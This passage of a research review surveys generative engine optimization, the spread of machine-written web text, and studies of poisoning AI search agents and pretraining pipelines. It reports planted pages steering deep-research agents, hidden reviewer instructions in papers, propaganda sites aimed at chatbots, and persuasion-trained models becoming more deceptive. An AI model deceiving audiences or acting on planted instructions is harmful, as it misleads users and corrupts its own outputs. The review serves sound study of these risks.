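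Those models only followed prompts. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained models on a ranker's preferences, using pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked documents from simulated competitions. With five players, each would win 20% of rounds by chance. The best trained agent won 75% of rounds against untrained copies of the same model and 60% against agents built on other models.

The trained agent also stayed closer to the original document than untrained agents did in most rounds. Closeness was measured as the share of sentences that followed from the original, which would detect many invented claims but not errors already in the text. Competition again drew all the players toward similar, highly relevant documents, and the trained agent's early advantage had shrunk by round 30.

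Keeping a ranking formula secret gives less protection if writers can practice on a different one. An agent trained on the ranker Contriever won 58% of rounds when ranked by BM25 and 50% when ranked by E5. An agent trained on E5 did much worse under other rankers, winning 27% to 29% of rounds.

*CHASE* distinguishes two possible meanings of Goodhart's law, that pages get worse and that the score becomes less informative. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents to better match the features most associated with a top rank, and was told to preserve their factual claims. The ranker never changed, and a separate model scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

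Average quality stayed roughly flat, though it rose for retail pages. But the correlation between quality and similarity to the winning profile, which was weak from the start, fell in all six subject areas. The average drop was 0.068, and for general web questions the correlation fell from 0.20 to about 0.10. Rewriting alone did not explain the decline. When the researchers ran rewrites that targeted random features in three of the areas, the correlation hardly changed in two and fell by 0.036 in the third, where rewriting for rank had lowered it by 0.104. An audit found invented material in 3.4% of the rewrites and no sign that the problem grew over time.

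*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) measured the pressure to rewrite a page when its competitors have rewritten theirs. On one answer engine, a page left unchanged in this situation had a visibility score of 18.0, compared with about 21 for a page rewritten with any of several tested methods.

### Training a model to win an audience

Rankers mostly reward relevance to a query, but human audiences also reward persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to persuade. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, voted for one. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. This is one round of the retraining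 process that Ferbach and colleagues analyzed, with two candidates per choice.

The table gives results for a variant of the method in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the untrained model. GPT-4o classified whether each text misrepresented its source.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
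|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The abstract's percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. "188.6% more disinformation" is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row, and a "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract also pairs that 14.0% with a 6.3% sales gain from the other training method.

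The improvement in persuasion with the simulated audience also appeared with human readers, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales text to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). It is less clear whether the false claims caused the wins. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while barely winning more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming less deceptive. The experiment shows that selecting for persuasion can increase deception, but it does not show that persuasion usually works through deception.

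### Search agents and planted evidence

Recent AI systems search repeatedly and can compare sources before answering, which might protect them from planted material. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open systems that search many times and write a report with citations. They added planted text to publicly editable pages in the experiment's search results, leaving the live web unchanged.

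The planted text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the topic. According to the abstract, 38% to 51% of the reports cited it. According to the introduction, that same range is the share of reports that mentioned the promoted item once the text had reached the agent. By the introduction's definition, the overall success rate would be roughly 22% to 39%. The researchers did not attack commercial systems, but they found that 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research went to user-generated content. That figure measures exposure to the risk, not successful manipulation.

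In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to such material. They cite a televised investigation in which chatbots recommended a fictitious fitness tracker. For their benchmark, HAE-GEO, they asked ten agents shopping questions and planted evidence for invented brands at three levels of apparent support. When an agent saw the planted evidence, it recommended the invented brand 27% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and the level of support.

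A prompt urging caution helped some agents much more than others. It reduced the rate for Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, from 32–38% to 11–24%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol hardly improved. Across all the agents, the share of runs that obtained independent evidence about the brand rose from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same at all three levels of apparent support for the brand, yet cautioned agents recommended the brand more often as that support grew, in 29% of runs at the weakest level and 39% at the strongest.

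Agents that had provisionally accepted a brand and then checked it often reversed that decision. With the cautionary prompt, nine of 11 (82%) did so at the weakest level, six of nine (67%) at the middle level and two of three (67%) at the strongest. These recovery rates rest on too few cases to show a trend, and it matters more that so few agents checked at all. The cautionary prompt also increased the amount of text the agents processed by about a quarter on average and made all ten agents' answers somewhat less useful.

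These agents were fooled far more often than the answering model in Naver's simulation, which almost never cited a misleading page. The difference in tasks may explain much of the gap. A page with a false date competes with pages that give the right one, whereas no accurate page is likely to contradict praise for a brand that doesn't exist.

### When competition improves content

In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same competition under two sets of rules. A user's agent used short profiles, written by the sites themselves, to choose which of 100 websites to consult before seeing any of their documents. The requests came from six months of real search traffic. After each simulated day, ten sites could revise their profiles using only their own selection records.

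After 60 days, those ten sites had gained 48.6% more exposure in the final answers, while the quality of the agent's choices had fallen by 1.25 points on a 100-point scale. The profiles had almost stopped changing by then, so the system was stable in the sense of *Performative Prediction* but worse for users. The harm came from requests for which none of the ten sites had relevant pages. In one example, the agent chose Academia.edu for a question about golf tourism in Spain, although the site's simulated profile invited requests about research and sustainability. The agent had chosen the site for similar questions before without using anything from it.

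Under the second set of rules, the agent also saw which similar requests each site had served well. It passed over sites that had revised their profiles but repeatedly supplied nothing useful. The quality of its choices rose to 0.9 points above the level before any site rewrote its profile, and the ten sites kept about 90% of their gain in exposure. The share of profile claims with no record of delivery behind them was 43.8% lower than under the first rules. The sites sought exposure under both sets of rules, but accurate claims were a better way to get it under the second. DeepSeek V4-Flash played all the roles in the main runs. The second rules also did better in shorter runs with two other models.

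The other simulations mostly fit this explanation, although they differ too much in their tasks and measures of quality to test it. Competition did little damage to content, and sometimes improved it, when writers worked from existing material and the grader rewarded relevance. Naver's synthetic pages drew on real ones, and the ranking competitions began with relevant documents and told the players to stay close to them. Deception was a bigger problem when the judge couldn't check a claim. El and Zou's simulated customers saw two sales pitches but not the product description, so an invented feature was as persuasive as a real one.

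Variety sometimes fell even when average quality was preserved. Human pages lost their places in both simulations of accumulation, and players in the ranking competitions converged on similar texts. But the documents in *CHASE* became only slightly more alike, if at all.

The remedy Guo and colleagues tested also requires giving the grader feedback on the outcome of each choice. An answer engine can record which pages its answers used, but a pretraining filter usually gets no feedback on whether a page improved the model.

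## Observations of the live web: how much content is written for AI systems

Simulations can show what might happen to the web, but not how much of it people already write with or for language models. A detector can estimate from the text alone, with some error, how much was written with a model, but whether text was written for a model depends on the writer's purpose.

### Machine-written pages

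Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated from January 2019 to August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. In August 2026, about 24% of the remaining pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch. It then grew by 4.6 points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

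A crawl contains old pages as well as new ones, so the AI-written share of a crawl lags behind the share among new pages. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of the Internet Archive in which about 35% of new English-language pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which classed nearly half of the English articles in its sample as mainly AI-generated. Graphite found that this share had been roughly level since early 2025, while the share of all pages kept climbing. Both can be true at once. For example, if half of new pages are AI-written and a fifth of the crawl is replaced each year, the AI-written share of the crawl will rise from 15% to 22% in a year, even if the share among new pages stays the same.

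The growth has been uneven.

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| On .com domains | 29.5% |
| On .org domains | 14.6% |
| On .edu domains | 6.1% |
| On .gov domains | 5.8% |
| On the best-linked domains | 11.6% |
| On the least-linked domains | 27.5% |

For the last two rows, the researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, an importance score computed from links. The top tier has about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, Harvard and the Internet Archive. The two lowest tiers hold 99% of domains and about 70% of pages, and account for 79% of the increase since late 2021. Their sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The difference between tiers hardly changes after adjusting for language, page length and type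 of domain.

A developer could therefore roughly halve the share of machine-written text by favoring well-linked sites, much as TrustRank did to avoid spam. However, the top tier of sites supplies only 2.7% of the pages.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

No detector is right every time, so the share of pages it flags is not the share that is machine-written. Call the flagged share f, the true share p, the fraction of machine-written pages that the detector catches s, and the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags e. Then

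f = p·s + (1 − p)·e

and solving for p gives

p = (f − e)/(s − e)

The main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and caught roughly 72.5% of fully machine-written English test texts. If it flagged 27% of English pages, those rates would imply that 33% were machine-written, since (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045) = 0.33. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this calculation in which the error rates vary with language, length, type of domain and links.

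The researchers measured e, the rate at which the open detector wrongly flags human text, on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web had very little machine-written text. They had set the detector to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The mistakes cluster on particular sites, so page templates, rather than the prose, may be triggering them. To check that the old pages were human-written, the researchers ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

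The catch rate, s, is less certain, because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be machine-written. The researchers took it from labeled test collections. For languages other than English it was only 36%, measured on text from 2023-era models, so the correction almost triples the flagged share. If the detector actually catches half of the machine-written text in those languages, the 17% estimate for non-English pages falls to about 12%.

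The estimate rests mostly on one detector, because the second, meant to provide independent evidence on pages with English text, did little better than chance on real pages according to the fitted model. For that reason, the researchers' interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. It also doesn't account for similarities between pages on the same site. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact level, since the same detector with the same settings flagged more and more pages over time.

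The study shows that crawlers collect machine-written text in bulk, in the same archive most developers start from. It doesn't measure optimization for AI systems, because the detectors look for signs of machine writing whatever its purpose.

### The advertising incentive

Some of these pages exist to earn advertising money. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising, counted more than five times as many low-quality AI-generated sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. DoubleVerify also found that ad requests from such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. An ad request is a page's call to an advertising system to fill a space, usually sent because a person or bot has loaded the page.

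Not every request leads to a sale, and DoubleVerify has a commercial interest in the problem because advertisers pay it to keep their ads off bad sites. Still, the figures suggest that publishers found the business worth expanding. Traffic to the sites quadrupled while their number rose more than fivefold, so average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth. That would be expected if making another site costs almost nothing, because the owner then needs only a few visits to each, whether from a search engine, a social network or a link in an AI answer.

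### Looking for optimization itself

According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), consultants most often recommend that publishers add question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, author information and structured data (code that labels a page's contents for machines). Each of these can also help readers, so counting them would not show which publishers added them for an answer engine.

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the editing instead. They built a set of 3,200 texts on health, finance, technology and travel, starting from 400 human-written pages that predate both ChatGPT and the term GEO. One language model polished each page's grammar and another wrote a new article from a summary of it, with no mention of GEO in either prompt. The original pages and these two versions made up the unoptimized texts. The researchers then applied eight optimization methods,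 one of them carried out by two people, to the human-written and AI-written articles, which gave 2,000 optimized texts.

Ordinary AI-text detectors did badly on this collection, though overall scores hid the problem. Pangram's commercial detector looked respectable until the researchers separated the texts by origin. It flagged about 81% of the unoptimized AI-written articles. GPTZero, a rival product, flagged only 7% of the hand-optimized texts.

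Chu and colleagues therefore trained their own detector on pairs. The detector gives each text a score z, and a higher score means that optimization is more likely. The training penalizes ordinary classification errors and adds two further penalties:

optimized pair: max(0, 2 − (z of optimized version − z of original))

polished pair: |z of polished version − z of original|

Suppose an original scores −1. If its optimized version scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, short of the required 2, so the penalty is 0.5. If the polished version scores −0.7, the penalty is 0.3, because polishing should not change the score. The original's author is the same for both texts in a pair, so learning to recognize AI authorship does not help the detector.

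This raised the detector's F1 score from 0.862 to 0.944. F1 combines the share of optimized texts found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The reported scores imply that the detector found 552 of the 602 optimized texts in the test set. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 240 unoptimized texts that began with a human writer and 14 of the 120 that a model had written from scratch.

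The field measurement used 1,000 queries from real users and the pages that Google Search and Google's Gemini model had returned for them. Of the 13,985 pages, 10,095 could be retrieved, and the detector flagged 898 of those (8.9%). Pages that Gemini used were flagged slightly more often than Google's ordinary results, at 9.3% against 7.9% when every query counts equally.

### What 8.9% means when the detector makes mistakes

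The 8.9% is the uncorrected share of search results that the detector flagged. Chu and colleagues call it an estimate and warn that detector errors affect it, but they did not correct for them. The formula that Visokay and colleagues' method builds on shows how much a correction could change the figure. The detector catches 91.7% of optimized texts, and it wrongly flags 0.8% of unoptimized texts of human origin and 11.7% of those written by a model. The corrected figure therefore depends on how many of the unoptimized search results are machine-written, which nobody measured.

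| Machine-written share of unoptimized pages | Combined false-positive rate | Corrected share of optimized pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 0% |

In the second row, 10,000 pages would include 610 optimized ones, of which the detector finds about 559. It also wrongly flags about 332 of the other 9,390, so more than a third of its flags are mistakes. This share is high even though the detector is right more than nine times in ten, because unoptimized pages far outnumber optimized ones.

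The laboratory rates may not hold for real pages. The unoptimized human texts came from only 14 publishers, and Pangram's open detector wrongly flagged old web pages at least four times as often as standard test texts. If the GEO detector's false-positive rate on real pages were 8.9%, every flag could be an error. Running the detector on search results archived before 2022 would measure that rate.

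Results for individual sites offer some reassurance. The detector flagged none of the 295 pages from the Cleveland Clinic, WebMD, Britain's National Health Service and PMC, a library of biomedical papers. It had not been trained on text from any of these sites. It also flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages, but its training examples of unoptimized text included Wikipedia. It flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages. Amazon sellers have good reason to optimize, but they also packed listings with specifications and search phrases long before answer engines existed, and the training collection contained no ordinary product listings.

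The flagged share also rises with a page's stated last-modified date, from 2.4% for 2023 to 7.0% for 2024, 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026. Machine-written text became more common over the same years, which would produce more false flags even if nobody optimized anything, but this probably can't explain the whole rise. If every unoptimized page from 2026 were machine-written, the laboratory rates would still imply that about 6% of that year's pages were optimized. However, those rates come from only 14 errors in 120 texts, and fewer than one page in five had a usable date. Publishers who keep these dates current may also be the ones most concerned with search.

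The result suggests that several percent of the pages in search results resemble text edited for answer engines. The detector cannot establish that anyone edited these pages for that purpose, and the result describes only pages that search systems returned, not the web as a whole.

### One operation, from supplier to answer

Researchers who survey web pages have to infer each page's purpose from its style. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, avoided some of this difficulty by paying a Chinese GEO company to publish two articles promoting a fictitious company. They noted which accounts posted the articles, collected the names of other clients from those accounts' other articles, and searched for those names to find more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a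 day of at least two other accounts.

The search led the researchers to 1,985 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms, Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. These accounts had published 466,357 articles that the researchers infer were paid promotion, which they call placements. Only the two articles they ordered themselves are known to be paid. An identified client is named in the title of 11% of the placements, and the researchers classified the rest by the format of the title, a text classifier or the account's history. When a person checked 72 accounts, the rule for deciding which accounts belonged to the network had accepted 60 of the 65 that did, but also 5 of the 7 that did not. Seven is too few to estimate how many of the 1,985 are ordinary accounts. The search also probably missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts it could have found.

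The accounts have hardly any human readers, and on Bilibili the median account has nine followers. Most published a promotional article as their first post. Pairs of accounts on different platforms posted articles under the same title a median of 32 minutes apart. Almost all the smaller clients sell ordinary goods and services such as skincare, supplements and exam courses, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam mostly found gambling, pornography and counterfeits.

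The articles increasingly look like answers to a shopper's question. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, ranked recommendation lists grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese chatbots were adding web search. Half of the list titles from 2026 contain the year. Such titles suit the way answer engines find pages, since *What Drives AI Citations?* found that the engines turn each question into several queries and rank pages by how closely they match in meaning. The timing doesn't prove the network was writing for chatbots, because the same titles would suit an ordinary search engine.

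The suppliers adapted as scrutiny increased. In March 2026, national television exposed GEO services, using ranked lists as its example. Titles with rankings fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. A 188-account campaign for one bicycle brand kept using rankings until early September, then dropped most of them within days, around the time regulators named GEO marketing in a bulletin. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then gave the brand's "real" standing.

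### Which cited pages came from the network

To see whether any of this reached users, Tang and colleagues asked nine Chinese and American AI assistants shopping questions and checked every cited page they could retrieve. They used three standards for tracing a page to the network.

- *Strict.* A network account wrote the page. This misses copies on other websites.
- *Extended.* The page also counts if its title matches a network article for the same client or its byline names a network account.
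- *Broad.* The page also counts if it mentions the client at all. This includes honest reviews and news reports.

Of 1,580 cited pages, 4.5% met the strict standard, 7.2% the extended one and 20% the broad one. The true share for these questions is probably between 4.5% and 20%. This range does not apply to AI answers in general, because the researchers chose nine product categories that the network was already targeting.

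A second set of 14 questions tested how often the assistants named the network's clients. For comparison, the researchers picked a leading brand outside the network in each category. The table shows five of the assistants and the overall result. One assistant, Metaso, did not complete the second set, so the overall naming rates cover the other eight.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
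|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| All | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% | 52% | 68% |

Wenxin's figures are high because its developer, Baidu, also owns Baijiahao, which received 27% of Wenxin's citations in the first set of questions. Of the Baijiahao accounts that had written about the relevant clients, 21% were cited by at least one assistant, compared with 1% on Bilibili. This resembles parasite SEO, in which a page benefits from the reputation of its host site.

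Clients appear in 52% of answers, but this doesn't show that the articles put them there, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the same brands without the articles. Some clients get genuine press coverage, and a brand with money for a long campaign may well have money for ordinary advertising and a decent product too. The leading brands aren't a suitable baseline, because their results show how often an assistant names a famous competitor, not how often it would have named the client without the articles. Even the difference between 52% and 68% could be due to chance, given only 14 questions.

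Other patterns in the data also don't clearly show that the articles had an effect. Clients with more placements were not named more often. Wenxin cited the network far more than 360 AI Search did, yet named the network's clients less. Answers did name a client much more often when a cited page mentioned it (59% against 15%), but those pages include independent coverage, so a popular brand would show the same pattern even without the articles.

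An experiment could isolate the effect of the articles by using brands with no prior reputation, and *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) describes such a design. The researchers invent brands in 80 uncommon product categories, publish an original product and several rewritten ones for each brand, and ask engines such as ChatGPT and Gemini to rank them. Each brand's products have the same specifications except for a small difference in price, so a consistent difference in rank should come mainly from the wording.

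### Invented products and ideas

Journalists and researchers have run less formal versions of this experiment. The best known aired in March 2026 on a consumer-rights program on China's national television. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a follow-up investigation by Beijing Youth Daily, reports that a company entered a nonexistent fitness tracker into a GEO system, which wrote several promotional articles and posted them online. Some AI assistants then included the tracker in their recommendations. According to Tang and colleagues, this took only days.

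Because the tracker did not exist, the planted articles must have caused the recommendations. The speed suggests that the models retrieved the articles rather than learned them in training, since developers do not retrain and release a model within days of an article being published. The broadcast is not evidence of how often the method works, because its producers would naturally choose an attempt that succeeded.

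GEO companies have a similar problem with their own evidence. An industry official told Beijing Youth Daily that the companies ask an assistant about a client before and after a campaign, and treat a new mention as basic delivery of the service. But assistants vary in their answers to the same question. If an assistant names a brand in 20% of its answers regardless of the campaign, the brand will be missing from the first answer and present in the second 16% of the time by chance. A company that tests ten questions once before and once after then has a better than 80% chance of at least one apparent success.

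*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week, but attempts with other topics mostly failed. An invented term has no competing pages, so a search for it can find only the planted ones. Competition from better sources may explain why the other topics did worse, but this result alone doesn't establish that.

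An earlier hoax required no optimization. Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher, posted two preprints about a disease she had made up, listing fictional organizations as funders and stating that the whole paper was invented. ThePrint reports that by mid-April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the disease "intriguing and relatively rare" and Perplexity was giving its prevalence as one in 90,000. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that some scientists also cited the preprints in their own work. A search for the disease could then turn up these citing papers, which looked like independent confirmation and would have remained even if the preprints were deleted.

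False claims can reach AI answers even when there are plenty of competing pages. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over the many real ones. Manipulation may also serve fraud rather than sales. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man manipulated Google's AI answers to pass as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. If the allegation is true, a false answer about one obscure person was useful because the victims relied on it to check his story.

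### Hidden instructions in research papers

In 2025, readers found instructions to AI reviewers hidden in some research papers, mainly computer science preprints. The authors had used white type or tiny letters so that people would miss the request for a favorable review but a language model reading the file would find it. Online sellers had long hidden keywords in the same way, as when a shirt seller wrote "movie" in the background color.

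These papers give unusually direct evidence of purpose, because text hidden from human readers isn't meant to inform them. Some authors said they had meant to catch reviewers who broke the rules by handing their work to a chatbot, but even then the text was written for a model. The discoveries don't show that the instructions changed any decision. They also don't show how common the wider practice is, because hidden text is easy to find once someone looks for it, while an abstract reworded to get a better review from an AI looks like any other abstract.

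### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda in many languages. The sites attract few human visitors, so some researchers suspect that they are really aimed at language models, a strategy the researchers call "LLM grooming". In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that leading chatbots were repeating false claims from the network.

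Later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues offered another explanation. They argued that chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation reflect data voids rather than successful manipulation. A data void is a subject with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever is there.

The two explanations predict different things. If the network has changed what models learn in training, its claims should appear even without web search, and even on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. If data voids are responsible, the claims should appear mainly on obscure subjects and fade once a reliable outlet publishes something. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has found it through search, so citation counts cannot show an effect on the model's weights.

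The explanations also overlap, because someone can flood the web to fill gaps left by a shortage of good sources. The invented disease and the made-up concept show that filling a gap can work. The publisher's intent and the shortage then both contribute, and a reliable article on the neglected subject might help more than a better propaganda detector.

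## Tracing experiments: does optimized content get through training-data filters

A web page can change a model's weights only if it passes the filters between a crawl and a training set. Several large pipelines are public, so researchers can run known text through their filters and see what gets through.

### How a quality classifier is made

The last filter is often a quality classifier, such as the small FineWeb-Edu model that predicts Llama 3 70B's ratings of educational value. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. It was prompted to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

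The small model has two parts. An existing embedding model turns a page into a list of numbers, e, that represents its content. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant:

score = w · e + c

The FineWeb-Edu team left the embedding model unchanged and fitted only w and c, using 410,000 of the rated pages. They rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with a 3 or higher, so a page needs a raw score of about 2.5. On the remaining 50,000 pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%, which measures agreement with Llama because the team treated Llama's ratings as correct.

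The classifier cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) to 1.3 trillion, less than 9% of the text. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). More than a quarter of FineWeb's text therefore comes from pages that would pass the filter if their scores rose by one point or less.

Developers have a good reason to filter this strictly. Training a 1.71-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. But the filter is an AI grader with a public scoring rule, so writers can aim for a high score.

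### What the classifier selects

A page's score depends partly on its subject, so a hotel's room descriptions start at a disadvantage no matter how well they are written. FineWeb-Edu contains proportionally more pages about education, history and politics than FineWeb does, and fewer about business, finance, entertainment, travel and real estate.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the filter's benefit comes from this kind of preference. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections, and trained one-billion-parameter models on different selections. The models averaged 51.6% on nine tests without a quality filter and 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's filter. They then drew pages at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats that the filter had produced. Models trained on these pages averaged 53.8%,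 which is 84% of the filter's gain.

Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore came from keeping useful kinds of pages and relatively little from finding the better pages of each kind. That hurts a seller with an ordinary product page, but it could help one who publishes a health explainer or a tutorial that mentions the product. The result doesn't hold for every classifier. For the one used in DCLM, another large public training set, topics and formats accounted for only 35% of the gain.

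DCLM's classifier works differently. Its makers trained it to recognize text that resembles a reference collection, which consists mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Developers often assume that such a classifier finds web pages similar to the reference or "gold" collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. If G is how common a type of page is in the gold collection and W is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier trained on equal samples of both gives it the score

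s = G / (G + W)

Suppose recipes make up 8% of the gold collection and 16% of the web, while physics explanations make up 1% of the gold collection and 0.1% of the web. Recipes score 0.33 and physics explanations score 0.91, although the gold collection contains eight times as many recipes. A page can therefore score well mainly because pages like it are rare on the web.

In the experiments, stricter filtering usually made models better at answering science questions but often worse at predicting the text of the gold collection. For two of the gold collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the collection worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Nait Saada and colleagues also built a gold collection large enough to train on and used it to filter the web again. The model trained on the filtered pages scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for the model trained on the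 collection itself. That collection was already a filtered slice of the web, so the result doesn't show that filtered pages train better models than hand-picked ones.

By this formula, if writers imitate the physics explanations until such text makes up 2% of the web, a classifier retrained on a new crawl would lower its score from 0.91 to 0.33. Retraining could correct for a style that writers overuse, though honest pages in that style would also score lower. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has no such correction, because Llama rated each page on its own.

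### The same page in a different style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how far style alone can raise a score. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. The prompt told the model to keep all the facts, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

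| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Pages that newly pass at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | more than 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the results section gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and about 7% for the Mixtral classifier. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps less than 9% of the text. At a threshold of 4, restyling still got about 1% of pages past FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

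In one example, the score for someone's notes on a cup of chocolate and rose tea increased from 0.52 to 2.76. FineWeb-Edu rounds that to 3, so the notes would enter a collection of educational text. The score for a lesson on binary code, which was already 4.17, did not increase. Average scores increased in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

Some of the increase may be justified, because the rating prompt awards points for coherence and clear writing, and a rewrite can improve both. But better organization doesn't make a tea review suitable for teaching in schools.

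To find the source of the error, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 pages with the same prompt. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that the small classifier overrates pages partly because the LLM that supplied its training examples did. However, the researchers picked the pages from those whose scores had changed most after restyling, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

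The experiment covers only the last filter. All the original pages had already passed FineWeb's earlier rules, and the researchers didn't send the rewritten versions through those rules again. They also didn't train a model on the result.

### HALFLIFE: following comments through a pipeline

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed text through more of the process. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text added to a web page by an outsider ends up in a training set. They applied it to public comments and to the pipeline behind Olmo 3. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

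P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on archived copies, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. The software that extracts text from page code kept 71.9% of these. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the English filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, which makes 5.5% overall. The whole chain is

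0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The filters score whole pages, and a few dozen added words change a page very little, so the added text benefits from the quality of the page around it, as in parasite SEO. This may also explain why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the added text over several rounds with feedback from the filters. Restyling had a larger effect for Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, who rewrote the entire page.

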